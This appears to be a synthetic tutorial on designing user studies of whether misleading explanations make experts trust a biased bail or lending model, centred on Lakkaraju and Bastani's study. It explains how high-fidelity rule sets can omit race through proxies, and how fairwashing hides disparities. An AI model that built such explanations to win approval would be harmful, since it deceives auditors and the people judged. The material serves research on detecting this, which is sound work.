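# How to design a user study that tests whether misleading explanations change experts' trust in a biased model

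## The question, and the first study that put it to experts

Judges, doctors and loan officers increasingly use predictive models, which are programs that take the facts of a case and forecast an outcome, such as whether a defendant will return for trial. The most accurate models are often too complex for their users to follow. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) therefore build a second, simpler account of how a model reaches its forecasts, for users to read instead. One purpose is to let domain experts catch a model that does something it should not, such as rating defendants by their race.

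An explanation of a model can look sound but leave out the one fact an expert would object to. The expert may then approve a model they would have rejected after reading its rules. A controlled study can test whether this happens. The researcher builds a model that experts have good reason to reject and prepares several explanations of it. Each expert is randomly assigned to see either the model's rules or one of the explanations, and the researcher compares how many approve the model in each group.

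Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether misleading explanations could lead people with legal training to trust a biased model for bail decisions. The two computer scientists posted the paper in November 2019 and presented it at a conference on AI, ethics and society the following February. Some months earlier, Aïvodji, Arai, Fortineau and colleagues had named the risk in *Fairwashing* (2019). They pointed out that laws granting a right to an explanation do not define a valid explanation, so a dishonest company could pick, from the plausible explanations of an unfair model, one that makes it seem fair. Lakkaraju and Bastani call their study the first to establish empirically that such explanations can mislead people.

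*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) extended the question to language models. Their explanations led users to accept more answers as correct, including, under one style of explanation, a large share that were wrong.

### The terms, on one bail decision

Police in the United States arrest over 10 million people a year. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for a trial that may be months away. The law allows release only if the judge believes that the defendant will neither flee nor commit another crime. The decision is therefore largely a forecast, and a model can make one by using a defendant's age, charge and record to label them risky or not risky.

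The model is a **black box** to a judge who sees its label but not how it works. The term describes what the judge can see, however simple or complex the model is. The bail study depends on this, because its black box consists of six plain rules and a default.

An **explanation** is the account a judge sees of how the model works. A **local** explanation covers one prediction, for example that this defendant was rated risky because he missed an earlier court date and has a prior arrest. A **global** explanation covers the whole model, usually with a short set of rules that approximates it for every defendant. Lakkaraju and Bastani consider local explanations suited to a judge who will review every case, and global ones suited to whoever must decide beforehand whether a court should use the model. Their study concerns that second decision, so it uses global explanations. These are based on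 a method from *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017), which approximates any classifier with a few if-then rules. One complaint in that paper was that a collection of local explanations leaves the reader unsure which of them applies to which kind of case.

A set of rules can label defendants just as the model can, so anyone with the data can run both on the same cases and count how often they agree. The share of agreement is the explanation's **fidelity**. In symbols, let $B$ be the model, $E$ the explanation and $x$ a defendant. With the simplest measure of error, the disagreement between the two is

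$$L(E,B) = \Pr\,[\,E(x) \neq B(x)\,],$$

and fidelity is $1 - L(E,B)$. An explanation that gives the model's label to 98 defendants in every 100 has a fidelity of 98%.

Fidelity compares outputs, not the reasons behind them. If a model labels people by race, and race is closely correlated with zip code in the data, an explanation that uses only zip code could match the model almost everywhere. Its fidelity would not reveal the substitution. Zip code is here a **proxy**, a permitted feature that can stand in for a forbidden one. According to Lakkaraju and Bastani, existing explanation methods typically aim for high fidelity on the assumption that an explanation that closely mimics a biased model will also show its bias. They set out to show that this assumption can fail. By a **biased model** they mean one that relies on a feature it should not use, though a model that errs systematically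 for some group of people is also biased.

**Trust** is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by what people say. For example, the judge might say that she would be comfortable with the model in her court. **Reliance** is behaviour. The judge relies on the model if its "risky" label leads her to jail a defendant she would otherwise have released, and if the label is wrong, this is **over-reliance**. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people deciding with AI advice, makes the same distinction. It matters because trust is a poor guide to reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) points out that people may claim to trust a system and then behave as though they did not. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect whether people follow a system. The bail study measured trust, since its participants said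 whether they would deploy the model but did not use it to decide any bail cases.

### How the bail study ran

Lakkaraju and Bastani used the records of about 32,000 defendants whom several state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The records include 37 features for each defendant, such as age, gender, race, marriage, rent, children, current charge and criminal record. The data also show whether each defendant fled or committed a new crime, and a defendant who did either counts as risky.

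The experts were 47 law students. Sixteen said they knew the bail process in depth, and the other 31 said they had at least some familiarity with it. Twenty-seven identified as male and 20 as female; 25 were White, 15 Asian, five African American and two Hispanic.

Before building anything, the researchers had these students set the standard by which they would later judge the bail model. Each student went through all 37 features and marked those that were relevant to a defendant's risk and those that a model should leave out. Race and gender received by far the most votes for omission, and the researchers treated them as the **prohibited features**. Prior jail incarcerations and prior failure to appear (the defendant has missed a court date before) received by far the most votes for relevance and became the **desired features**.

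Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model to violate that standard. It uses race and gender, and it ignores prior incarcerations and prior failures to appear. Its rules first divide defendants by race. For those who are not African American, the rules use the criminal record. A prior felony combined with an active crime status means risky, and no prior convictions means not risky. For African American defendants, no rule uses the criminal record. A man who does not pay rent is labeled risky, and so is anyone who lives without a partner and did not go to college. Being 35 or over with children points to not risky, as does a wage of at least 70,000 dollars. Defendants whom no rule covers are labeled not risky by default.

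This model correctly predicted 83.28% of the recorded outcomes in the quarter of the data that the researchers had set aside for testing. No one could tell from that figure alone how the model treats race.

An algorithm then produced three global explanations of the model, under different constraints on which features could or should appear. The first leaves out both the prohibited pair of features, race and gender, and the desired pair. The second includes both pairs. The third includes only the desired pair, and the researchers print it beside the model for comparison. It resembles rules a cautious court might write. It divides defendants by current charge, felony or misdemeanour, and by number of earlier arrests. Within those groups it mainly uses missed court dates and time in jail, and gives less prominence to home ownership, children and schooling.

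All three explanations imitate the model closely, with fidelities of 97.3% for the one with neither pair, 98.9% for the one with both, and 98.2% for the one with only the desired pair. At 98.2%, the explanation and the model disagree on roughly 150 of some 8,000 test defendants. Lakkaraju and Bastani wanted the three scores close together because a reader might distrust an explanation just for imitating the model poorly. They argue that since the scores differ by at most 1.6 points, a difference in trust must come from what the explanations contain.

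Forty-one of the 47 students took part in the comparison, which ran online. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of four **arms**, or experimental conditions. Participants in the **true-model arm** saw the model's actual rules, while those in the other three arms saw one of the explanations but not the rules. The researchers warned everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, and set no time limit.

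Every participant was then told that the material was an explanation, generated by state-of-the-art machine learning, of a black box designed to assist judges with bail decisions. Participants answered one yes/no question, "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?", and were then asked to give their reasons in their own words.

### What the students answered

| What participants saw | Race and gender appear | Prior incarcerations and failures to appear are included | Fidelity | Would trust the model enough to deploy it |
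|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both pairs | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither pair | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the desired pair only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. Fewer than one in ten of the students who read its rules would have deployed it, compared with nearly nine in ten of those who read the explanation with only the two desired features. Lakkaraju and Bastani report a ratio of 9.8. Each proportion is based on about ten people, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to one or two unusual students.

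The explanation with both pairs is the most useful check on what drove the answers. It had the same form, algorithm and introduction as the other two explanations, and the highest fidelity of the three. Nine in ten students who saw it refused to approve the model. If students had approved the model because a tidy set of rules looked professional, they should have approved it here too. This explanation also included the features they had asked for, which the model's own rules lacked, but those features made almost no difference once the explanation showed race and gender.

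When the explanations left out race and gender, including the desired features may have increased trust a little. Approval was 88% with the explanation that included them and 70% with the one that did not, a difference of about two answers in arms this small. Lakkaraju and Bastani are suitably tentative, writing only that participants "appear" to trust the model more often when the desired features are included.

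The participants' written reasons are consistent with this. The researchers interpreted them as showing that trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the material. The warning about correlation did not prevent this. A student who heeded it might have reasoned that a model could use race even if the rule set describing it did not mention race, but most of those who saw such a rule set said they trusted the model.

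A later result from people without expertise is consistent with this. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five common tools for visualising how a model works, and found that the better users understood a biased model, the less they trusted it. This was mostly because clearer visualisations made the bias easier to see, and people who saw it trusted the model less.

### When an explanation counts as misleading

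Lakkaraju and Bastani give the idea of a misleading explanation a formal definition, and the rest of the study's design follows from it. Write $O(E) = 1$ if the user trusts the model $B$ after seeing the explanation $E$, and $O(E) = 0$ if not. Write $O^*(B) = 1$ if trusting $B$ is the correct choice, and $O^*(B) = 0$ if it is not. The explanation $E$ is misleading when

$$O(E) \neq O^*(B),$$

that is, when the user's verdict given the explanation differs from the correct verdict on the model.

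Under this definition, an explanation misleads a judge if it makes her distrust a good model or trust a bad one, although the bail study tests only the second case. The definition also doesn't require intent, so a company could accidentally publish a misleading explanation by running a standard method on data full of proxies.

The definition does not depend on whether the explanation describes the model correctly. The explanation with both pairs of features is inaccurate, because it refers to prior incarcerations and missed court dates, which the model does not use. It still does not count as misleading, because the students who saw it reached the same verdict as those who saw the real rules. An accurate explanation can also mislead. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 lay participants a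 model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. The explanations were accurate but almost entirely irrelevant. The participants who were given the most explanatory information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the rest, and they reported more trust in it than those who were given the least.

$O(E)$ is the easier of the two quantities in the definition to measure, because researchers can show people the explanation and ask for their verdict. The correct verdict $O^*(B)$ is harder, because no dataset records whether a model deserves trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani estimated it from the participants who saw $B$ itself. Only 9.1% of that group would deploy the model, so the researchers took the correct verdict to be no. "Correct" here therefore means what people with the relevant training conclude when they can read the rules. The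 black box had to be a readable set of rules because participants in the true-model arm could not have understood a large neural network.

The definition is for a single user who gives a single answer, but the study's results are percentages. Lakkaraju and Bastani read low percentages as a no and high percentages as a yes. On that reading, the explanation with neither pair and the one with only the desired pair are both misleading.

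They had also adopted a theory of how users decide whether to trust a model, and it guided how they built the model and the explanations. The theory sorts features into desired ones, prohibited ones and ones the user is indifferent to. An explanation is acceptable if it includes the desired features and omits the prohibited ones. The theory predicts that the user will trust the model exactly when the explanation is acceptable and its fidelity is high enough. If the user can read the model's own rules, trust depends on acceptability alone.

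Lakkaraju and Bastani conclude that the theory estimates real verdicts well, and it does get three of the four arms right. Taken literally, however, it predicts that students would reject the model when the explanation included neither pair of features, because the desired features were missing, but 70% of them accepted it. All four results fit a simpler theory that these participants objected to race and gender and approved almost anything else that looked reasonable. This is closer to the researchers' own summary of the written reasons.

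### What Lakkaraju and Bastani concluded, and the follow-up with six students

Lakkaraju and Bastani's main conclusion is that a high-fidelity explanation can be used to manipulate users' trust. They attribute this to correlations between features. When other features carry enough information to reconstruct race or gender, an explanation can omit these prohibited features and still reproduce the model's labels. They infer that someone acting in bad faith could persuade the intended users to accept a model that relies on attributes those users forbid.

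They propose two ways to counter this and ran a small test of one, which lets users question the model instead of giving them a finished explanation. MUSE, the program that produced the study's explanations, was designed to allow this. A judge can ask how the model treats defendants of different races or genders, and MUSE returns a set of rules that divides defendants by those features first. Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues had already argued for this ability in 2017, because a generic explanation may leave out the feature the user cares about. The bail study's most persuasive explanation left out both race and gender.

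The six students who had not taken part in the main comparison explored the model in this way. One of them (16.7%) trusted it, which Lakkaraju and Bastani note is much closer to the 9.1% in the true-model arm than to the results for the misleading explanations. One more person trusting the model would have doubled the figure, so the result is better taken as a reason to run the experiment properly than as evidence that questioning protects users.

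The doctors, healthcare professionals and policymakers interviewed for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) strongly preferred interactive explanations to fixed ones, but interaction may not make people more careful. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people assessed loan applications. One group saw only the model's advice, while the others could also explore explanations of it through a dashboard or in conversation. Agreement with the model was 74% in the first group and between 85% and 89% in the others, which also over-relied on it more. The effect of interaction may depend on what users already suspect. The six law students had already voted on which features a bail model must not use, and they had a tool that could tell them whether the model used those features. A user with no particular suspicion may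 just find more reasons to agree.

The other remedy is causal explanation, which tells the user how a prediction would change if a feature changed. The study's explanations give only rules that happen to reproduce the predictions. A causal explanation of the bail model would be hard to give without mentioning race. For example, the model labels as risky an African American man with no criminal record, no children and a low wage who does not pay rent. If only his race is changed, the label becomes not risky. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that causal explanations may address the problem, but they did not show one to their participants.

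## Building a biased model and explanations that hide the bias

A study of misleading explanations needs a model whose fault the researcher can demonstrate. Otherwise, a critic can argue that the model was acceptable and that the participants who approved it were not misled. Researchers have established the fault in four ways, and the choice affects which conclusions a study can support.

### How a researcher can know that the model is biased

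Lakkaraju and Bastani relied on the law students' votes to define bias, so their model is biased in the sense that it breaks a norm these students had stated. The researchers therefore did not have to impose their own view of what a court may consider. But a vote on a list of feature names gives little evidence of how the students would judge a feature that merely correlates with race. It also does not measure harm, since a model could use race and still label the same share of each group risky.

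Correll and colleagues wrote the bias in by hand. Their bar exam model is a single rule that fails Black men and passes everyone else. The bias is clear from the rule itself, without any measurement, so this model is the easiest of the four to show is biased. But it is less realistic than a model that a court or bank might buy, where the bias would probably be mixed in with sensible predictors and might be harder to spot.

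Another option is to measure a gap in outcomes between groups. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, took about 14,000 past loans from the lending website Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender. They assigned it so that two women repaid on time for every three who were late, with the ratio reversed for men. A model trained on these records learned to favour men. The researchers express its bias as demographic parity, which is the acceptance rate for women divided by the acceptance rate for men. Among the ten applicants that a participant saw in each round, the model accepted 40% of the women and 60% of the men:

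$$\text{parity} = \frac{0.40}{0.60} \approx 0.67.$$

US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio this low does not by itself prove that the model is at fault, because the two groups may really differ in the outcome the model predicts. Goyal and colleagues avoid this question by inventing the link between gender and repayment.

A measured gap can also reveal bias in a model that doesn't use the protected feature as an input. For some participants, the lending model used the borrower's university instead of gender, and the universities included women's colleges. The researchers chose only liberal arts colleges of similar rank, so that participants would not react to prestige. They also checked that no other feature on the screen could stand in for gender, because otherwise they could not have said which feature was the source of the bias. On a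 scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), university's association with gender was at least 0.417, and the next strongest categorical feature's was 0.082. The check mattered because the explanations helped participants notice the bias when the model used gender but not when it used university.

In medicine, a researcher can often compare the model's output with the right answer. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which researchers deliberately trained models to err on certain patients. One model, presented to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia, had learned to predict age from chest X-rays and gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. A doctor may reasonably consider a patient's age, but a model that predicts pneumonia from age alone will be wrong about many old patients who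 have something else. Researchers can therefore show that the model is faulty without having to agree on which features it should use.

The meaning of "misled" depends on these choices. Clinicians who are misled make wrong diagnoses, which the researcher can count. But a law student is misled if she approves a model that her peers would reject, so the researcher has to show that they would reject it.

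### Why the researcher has to ask about norms

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) found in *Explaining Models* that many people do not object to a court tool that uses race. They recruited 160 crowd workers in the United States and showed them predictions of whether Florida defendants would reoffend. Half saw a model trained on the raw court records, in which race counted against African American defendants. The other half saw a model trained on records that the researchers had processed to remove most of that effect. Each participant judged six defendants and rated, from 1 to 7, how fairly the software made each prediction.

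One of the four explanation styles showed which single change to a defendant would have reversed the prediction. For some defendants, that was a change of race. This style exposed the problem more plainly than the others and lowered the fairness ratings, but only among people who thought it unfair to use race. The 33.1% of participants who considered using race fair or were neutral rated the raw model no less fair than the processed one.

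The statistical support for this is modest. Dodge and colleagues did not find the expected effect of explanation style in their first analysis ($p = 0.66$). It appeared only when they accounted for attitudes to race, and the interaction with those attitudes was borderline ($p = 0.05$). They measured the attitudes at the end of the session, using ratings on five pairs of adjectives such as "unethical" and "ethical", so the explanations may have influenced the answers.

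Even so, a study like the one on bail would be seriously weakened if a third of participants didn't object. If those people approved the model even after reading its rules and everyone else rejected it, approval in the true-model arm would be 33%, and a misleading explanation could add at most 67 percentage points instead of about 90. A researcher who hadn't asked about norms might then blame the explanation for approvals from people who knew about the race rule and accepted it. The students' votes protected the bail study against this mistake.

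### How an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead

Once the model is ready, the researcher needs an explanation that imitates it well but does not show the prohibited feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove with a two-feature example that this is possible even at 100% fidelity.

Call the first feature $x_1$ and suppose that experts want the model to use it. Call the second $x_2$ and suppose that they forbid it. Each case gets a random value of $x_1$ from a standard normal distribution, and $x_2$ always has the same value as $x_1$. The model $B$ looks only at the prohibited feature, while the explanation $E$ refers only to the desired one:

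$$B(x_1,x_2) = \mathbb{1}[x_2 \ge 0], \qquad E(x_1,x_2) = \mathbb{1}[x_1 \ge 0].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The model and the explanation both output 1 for a case in which both features equal 0.7, and both output 0 if the features equal −1.2. They could disagree only about a case such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$, and no such case occurs, so the error $L(E,B)$ is zero. To an expert who reads $E$, the model appears to use the right feature, although it uses only the wrong one.

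Fidelity misses the substitution because it is an average over cases that occur in the data. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos distinguish decision fidelity from explanation fidelity. Decision fidelity is high if someone could work out the decision from the case and its explanation. Explanation fidelity measures how closely the importance given to each feature matches that in a trusted reference explanation. In the two-feature example, $E$ has perfect decision fidelity but fails on explanation fidelity, because it gives all the importance to a feature that the model ignores. The fidelity scores in the bail study measure decision fidelity.

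Schneider and colleagues also prove that an observer can catch the omission of a feature by finding two cases that differ only in that feature and receive different decisions. They note that the data may not contain such a pair. In the two-feature example they never do, so a person who had only the record of past decisions could not tell that $E$ was wrong. A person who could submit invented cases to the model could discover the error with just one, such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$. Participants in the main bail comparison had neither the records nor the chance to try cases, so their position resembled that of someone who receives a finished explanation from a vendor.

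### The general condition

Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, so Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a second theorem. It gives a sufficient condition for a misleading explanation to exist when the prohibited features can be recovered only approximately from the others.

The theorem relies on their theory of trust, so "acceptable" again means with the desired features and without the prohibited ones. Let $B$ be an unacceptable model and $E$ the best explanation of it, with no restriction on features. Let $B_+$ be the acceptable model that comes closest to $B$. The first quantity that matters is how far apart these two models are:

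$$\epsilon_R = L(B_+, B).$$

If zip code and income reveal race almost perfectly, $B_+$ can reconstruct race internally, and $\epsilon_R$ is close to zero.

The model $B_+$ may itself be too complex to show to anyone. Let $E'$ be its best explanation without restrictions and $E_+$ its best acceptable explanation. The cost of insisting on acceptable features is then

$$\epsilon_A = L(E_+, B_+) - L(E', B_+).$$

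Lakkaraju and Bastani print these two terms in the opposite order, evidently a slip, since the difference could then never be positive. They expect $\epsilon_A$ to be small, because $B_+$ does not use the prohibited features and an explanation of it should not need them. Finally, let $\epsilon_+$ be the largest error that users tolerate before they stop believing an explanation. If

$$L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \le \epsilon_+,$$

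then $E_+$ is acceptable and accurate enough for users to believe it, although the model it describes is one they would reject.

The proof uses one fact about disagreement. If two models give different labels to a case, a third model must disagree with at least one of them. The error between any two models is therefore no larger than the sum of their errors with respect to a third. Applying this twice, with $B_+$ as the intermediate model, gives

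$$L(E_+,B) \le L(E_+,B_+) + \epsilon_R = L(E',B_+) + \epsilon_A + \epsilon_R \le L(E,B_+) + \epsilon_A + \epsilon_R \le L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A.$$

The middle inequality holds because $E'$ is the best explanation of $B_+$, so $E$ cannot explain it better. As an invented example, suppose the best explanation disagrees with the biased model on 1% of cases, the best acceptable model disagrees with the biased model on 2%, and leaving out features adds another half a percentage point. The 2% counts twice in the bound, so the total is 5.5%. If users will believe any explanation that matches the biased model at least 90% of the time, there is a misleading explanation they will believe.

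The theorem helps researchers choose data for the experiment. An explanation that omits race is itself a model without race, so it cannot imitate $B$ better than the best such model. If nothing else in the data reveals race, and race makes a large difference to the labels, every explanation that omits it will have visibly poor fidelity, and the experiment cannot be run in this form. The theorem does not show that anyone will be fooled. Its wording is "potentially misleading" because the verdicts come from the theory of acceptable features, which the students in the bail study did not follow in every arm.

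### What the rule-set method optimises

The bail explanations are rule sets with two levels. An outer condition picks out a group of defendants, such as those facing a felony charge, and inner rules describe how the model treats them. MUSE, the program that Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted, searches a large pool of candidate rules for the set with the best total score. A set scores higher if it matches the model's labels more often and is easier to read, with fewer conditions, less overlap between rules and fewer defendants whom no rule covers. Separate limits cap the number of rules, the length of each rule and the number of outer groups.

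To adapt the method, the researchers remove every candidate condition that mentions a prohibited feature, so no rule set can contain one, even if it would improve the imitation. They also add a reward for each desired feature that appears in the rule set, and the optimization weighs this reward against fidelity and readability. The reward depends only on whether the feature appears, so a single rule that mentions missed court dates can earn it, even if that rule affects very few people.

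This arrangement let the researchers produce all three explanations with the same program by changing only the lists of prohibited and desired features. For the explanation that shows everything, they put race and gender on the desired list. They also built the biased model with this program, by fitting it to the defendants' recorded outcomes instead of a model's labels. Participants in all four arms therefore saw material in the same format, so differences in wording or layout are unlikely to have caused the result.

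The program uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The false statements in the explanation are rules that happen to predict the model's labels, and nobody wrote them by hand. An honest user of such a method would get the same kind of rules.

### Hidden inputs and hidden outcomes

One could object that these explanations hide very little of what matters to defendants, because their fidelity is so high. The explanation with only the desired features gives 98.2% of defendants the same label as the model. If the model labels African American defendants risky more often than others, the explanation will mostly do so too. A court that used the explanation instead of the model to make decisions would jail nearly the same people.

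An explanation that rarely disagrees with the model has little room to hide a gap between groups. Suppose the two disagree on a share $d$ of all cases, and the smaller of two groups makes up a share $\pi$ of the cases. The gap between the groups' rates in the explanation can then differ from the gap in the model by at most $d/\pi$. With $d = 1.8\%$ and two groups of equal size, that is 3.6 percentage points. If the model labels one group risky 20 points more often than the other, the explanation must show a gap of at least 16.4 points.

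The students therefore must have judged the model by which inputs it uses rather than by a difference in outcomes. They saw no rates for either group, and the rates would have looked much the same in every arm. A model's use of a forbidden input is still a serious matter, and the law often treats it as one. US lenders, for instance, may not consider gender when they allocate loans. The bail study shows that an explanation can hide a forbidden input from people who care about it. But Lakkaraju and Bastani report no risk rates by race for the model or its explanations, so the study cannot show that an explanation hid a disparity.

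An explanation can be designed to hide part of a disparity. The algorithm in *Fairwashing* searches for rule lists that agree with the model but have a smaller gap between the groups, without banning any features. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) used four datasets and found explanations with less than half of the model's disparity at fidelities above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit default. The lowest figure is for reoffending, where the models' rates for the two racial groups differed by 24 to 28 points. For credit default the gap was only about 3 points, so there was little disparity to hide.

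High fidelity therefore limits how much disparity an explanation can conceal, but some concealment is still possible. Aïvodji and colleagues also found that the manipulated explanations had only slightly lower fidelity than ordinary ones of the same type, so the score would not reveal the manipulation. A researcher making a claim about outcomes should compute the rates for each group from both the model and the explanation, and report both sets. If the gap between groups is nearly the same in both, the material can test whether people notice a forbidden input, but not whether an explanation hides unequal treatment.

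### True but irrelevant detail

Unlike the bail explanations, the material in the bar exam study contains no false statements. Correll and colleagues, who published the study in July 2026, borrowed the term "trust junk" for explanatory material that raises trust in a model without helping anyone assess it.

They built their bar exam model on records of about 20,000 law graduates who took the exam between 1991 and 1997. Their single rule is right for 93.7% of them, but 94.8% of the candidates passed, so a model that predicted that everyone would pass would have been more accurate.

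The researchers then filled a dashboard with accurate information that did not reveal the rule, using four techniques. They gave far more detail than a yes-or-no prediction needs. They added marks of authority, including the size of the dataset and the name of the prestigious university whose computer scientists had built the model. They also included the 93.7% figure, without a baseline for comparison. They displayed every feature in the data, which suggested that the model used them all. Finally, they chose facts that made the model look good. For example, the dashboard showed three similar candidates with their actual exam results instead of the model's predictions. Most Black men in the records had passed, so showing actual results hid the model's prediction that every Black man would fail.

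The researchers randomly assigned the 83 participants to three arms. The basic arm of 28 people saw where the model came from, a candidate's profile and the model's decision. A second arm of 27 also saw the accuracy figures. The remaining 28 saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and the profiles of similar candidates. Everyone judged whether each of eight candidates would pass, then answered questionnaires. For three of the measures, Correll and colleagues give a single figure for the two arms with less information, and the table marks these figures as pooled.

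| Measure | Basic | With accuracy figures | Everything | Difference between arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% (pooled) | 69.5% (pooled) | 82.6% | p = 0.0025 |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 75.3% (pooled) | 75.3% (pooled) | 89.3% | p = 0.008 |
| Trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 | p = 0.012 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 26.4 (pooled) | 26.4 (pooled) | 34.2 | p = 0.001 |
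| Model is fair across race (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 | p = 0.035 |

The behavioural evidence is the most persuasive. Participants who saw everything went along with nearly nine in ten of the model's mistakes. They also trusted the model more than participants in the basic arm did. Trust among participants in the middle arm did not differ significantly from either of the other arms.

The results on fairness are much weaker. The arms did not differ significantly on whether the model was fair across gender ($p = 0.48$), biased overall ($p = 0.16$) or ethical ($p = 0.13$). Only the question about race showed a significant difference ($p = 0.035$), which is not strong evidence when it is the smallest of four p-values. Average ratings on all four questions tended towards greater fairness as the information increased, and with 28 people per arm, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.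 The study supports the claim that irrelevant detail makes people follow and trust a biased model, but its evidence that such detail makes the model look less biased is only suggestive.

It is also unclear which part of the dashboard caused the effect, because the fullest version added the charts and the similar candidates together. The charts are mostly clutter, but the similar candidates obscure the pattern by showing real results where a reader would expect predictions. An arm with only the charts would have separated the effect of the amount of information from the effect of selective evidence.

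In their written answers, 12 of the 28 participants in the basic arm mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in the other arms. Across the whole study, only three people came close to describing what the model relied on, and nobody got it fully right. The study did not show participants in any arm the rule itself, so it has no counterpart to the 9.1% in the bail study. Few people would probably approve a model after reading that it fails all Black men, but the study did not measure this.

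An auditor could detect the false attribution in the bail explanation by comparing it with the model's rules and finding features that the model does not use. Checking for accuracy would not expose the irrelevant detail on the bar exam dashboard, because every number there is correct. An auditor of such material needs to check whether it includes the fact a reader would need to reject the model.

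### Checks on the material before the study runs

Several faults in the study materials can cause a difference between arms that is unrelated to hidden bias. A researcher can find most of them before recruiting experts, who are usually scarce.

Matching the explanations' overall fidelity, as the bail study did, is necessary but can hide a large difference within a group. The bar exam model is an extreme example because it fails every Black man and passes everyone else. An explanation that reads "everyone passes" would be wrong about the model only for Black men. The reported accuracies imply that Black men make up at most 11.5% of the candidates, since at most 5.2% of all candidates failed and the model wrongly fails at most 6.3%. This useless explanation would therefore have a fidelity of at least 88.5% overall, but zero for the only group that the model mistreats. Researchers should report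 fidelity for each group, along with the score of a trivial explanation that gives everyone the same label.

The bar exam study suggests that the amount of information can raise trust, so a misleading explanation should not be longer than the material it is compared with. In the bail study, the most persuasive explanation has eight rules, most with three conditions, while the model has six rules with one or two conditions each. The extra length might account for a few of the approvals, but it is unlikely to explain a difference between 9% and 88%. In a study with a smaller effect, the same mismatch would be a serious problem. Researchers can equalise the number and length of rules directly by using the rule-set method's limits on both.

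Participants who cannot follow an explanation may approve the model because they are confused, and the result will look the same as if the explanation had misled them. In the hospital trial, the heatmaps marked areas of bone that have nothing to do with pneumonia, yet clinicians still did badly with the biased model. Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who has never seen a heatmap may not infer from one over a collarbone that the model is guessing the patient's age.

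In a small pilot, the researcher can test for this by giving people an explanation and a few new cases, then asking what the model would predict for each and which features it appears to use. Dodge and colleagues included a simple version in their main study by asking participants to pick out a feature that the software did not use, and all of them passed. Goyal and colleagues walked participants through a full example before the task and later asked whether the model met the 80% standard. Questions about race or gender show participants what to look for, so they are best kept for the pilot, with people who will not take part in the main study.

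**Visibility of the bias.** Participants in the true-model arm can give the correct verdict only if they notice the fault when they read the rules. The researcher should first show the rules to a few people from the same profession and ask them to describe, in their own words, how the model treats different groups, and then to say whether they would accept it. If they overlook the race rule, the researcher needs to simplify the model or make its layout clearer. If they see the rule but don't mind it, as a third of the participants did in the study by Dodge and colleagues, changing the layout won't help, and the researcher has to choose a different bias or a different group of experts.

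## Which comparison conditions answer which question

When 88% of a group of law students say they would deploy a biased model, the explanation they read may have persuaded them, or they may have been willing to deploy almost any model a court presented to them. To tell which, the researcher needs a comparison group that saw something else, and what that group saw determines what the comparison can show.

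| Compare | With | What the difference identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after a misleading explanation | Approval after reading the model's rules | Whether the explanation conceals something that would have changed the verdict |
| Approval after a misleading explanation | Approval with no explanation | Whether the explanation raises trust |
| Approval after a misleading explanation | Approval after a placebo, meaning an explanation with no connection to the model | Whether the content raises trust, or just having an explanation |
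| The rise in approval that an explanation causes for a biased model | The rise it causes for a fair model | Whether the explanation persuades in general or makes the two models harder to tell apart |

### Concealing a fault and raising trust

The bail study compared misleading explanations with the model's own rules. Of the students who saw the most persuasive explanation, 88% trusted the model, compared with 9.1% of those who read the rules. This gap shows that the explanation left out something that mattered to the students. No group judged the model without an explanation, so the 9.8-fold increase in trust that Lakkaraju and Bastani report is relative to students who had read the rules.

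Let $a_M$ be the approval rate after the misleading explanation, $a_0$ the rate with no explanation and $a_R$ the rate after reading the rules. Then

$$a_M - a_R = (a_M - a_0) + (a_0 - a_R).$$

The difference $a_M - a_0$ is the trust the explanation adds, and $a_0 - a_R$ is the trust disclosure takes away. The bail study measured only their sum, about 79 percentage points.

If 80% of the students would have approved the model with no explanation, the explanation added only 8 points and disclosure accounts for the other 71. If only 30% would have approved it, the explanation added 58 points and disclosure accounts for 21. Both values of $a_0$ are invented, and the published results are compatible with either. If approval without an explanation is already 80%, a court gains little by ignoring vendors' explanations and needs to demand the rules. If it is 30%, the court would be much better off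 with no explanation than with a misleading one.

I don't think the missing figure is easy to guess.

A student who hears that a tool for judges was built with state-of-the-art machine learning may assume that someone has checked it. Another student may refuse on principle to deploy a model she knows nothing about.

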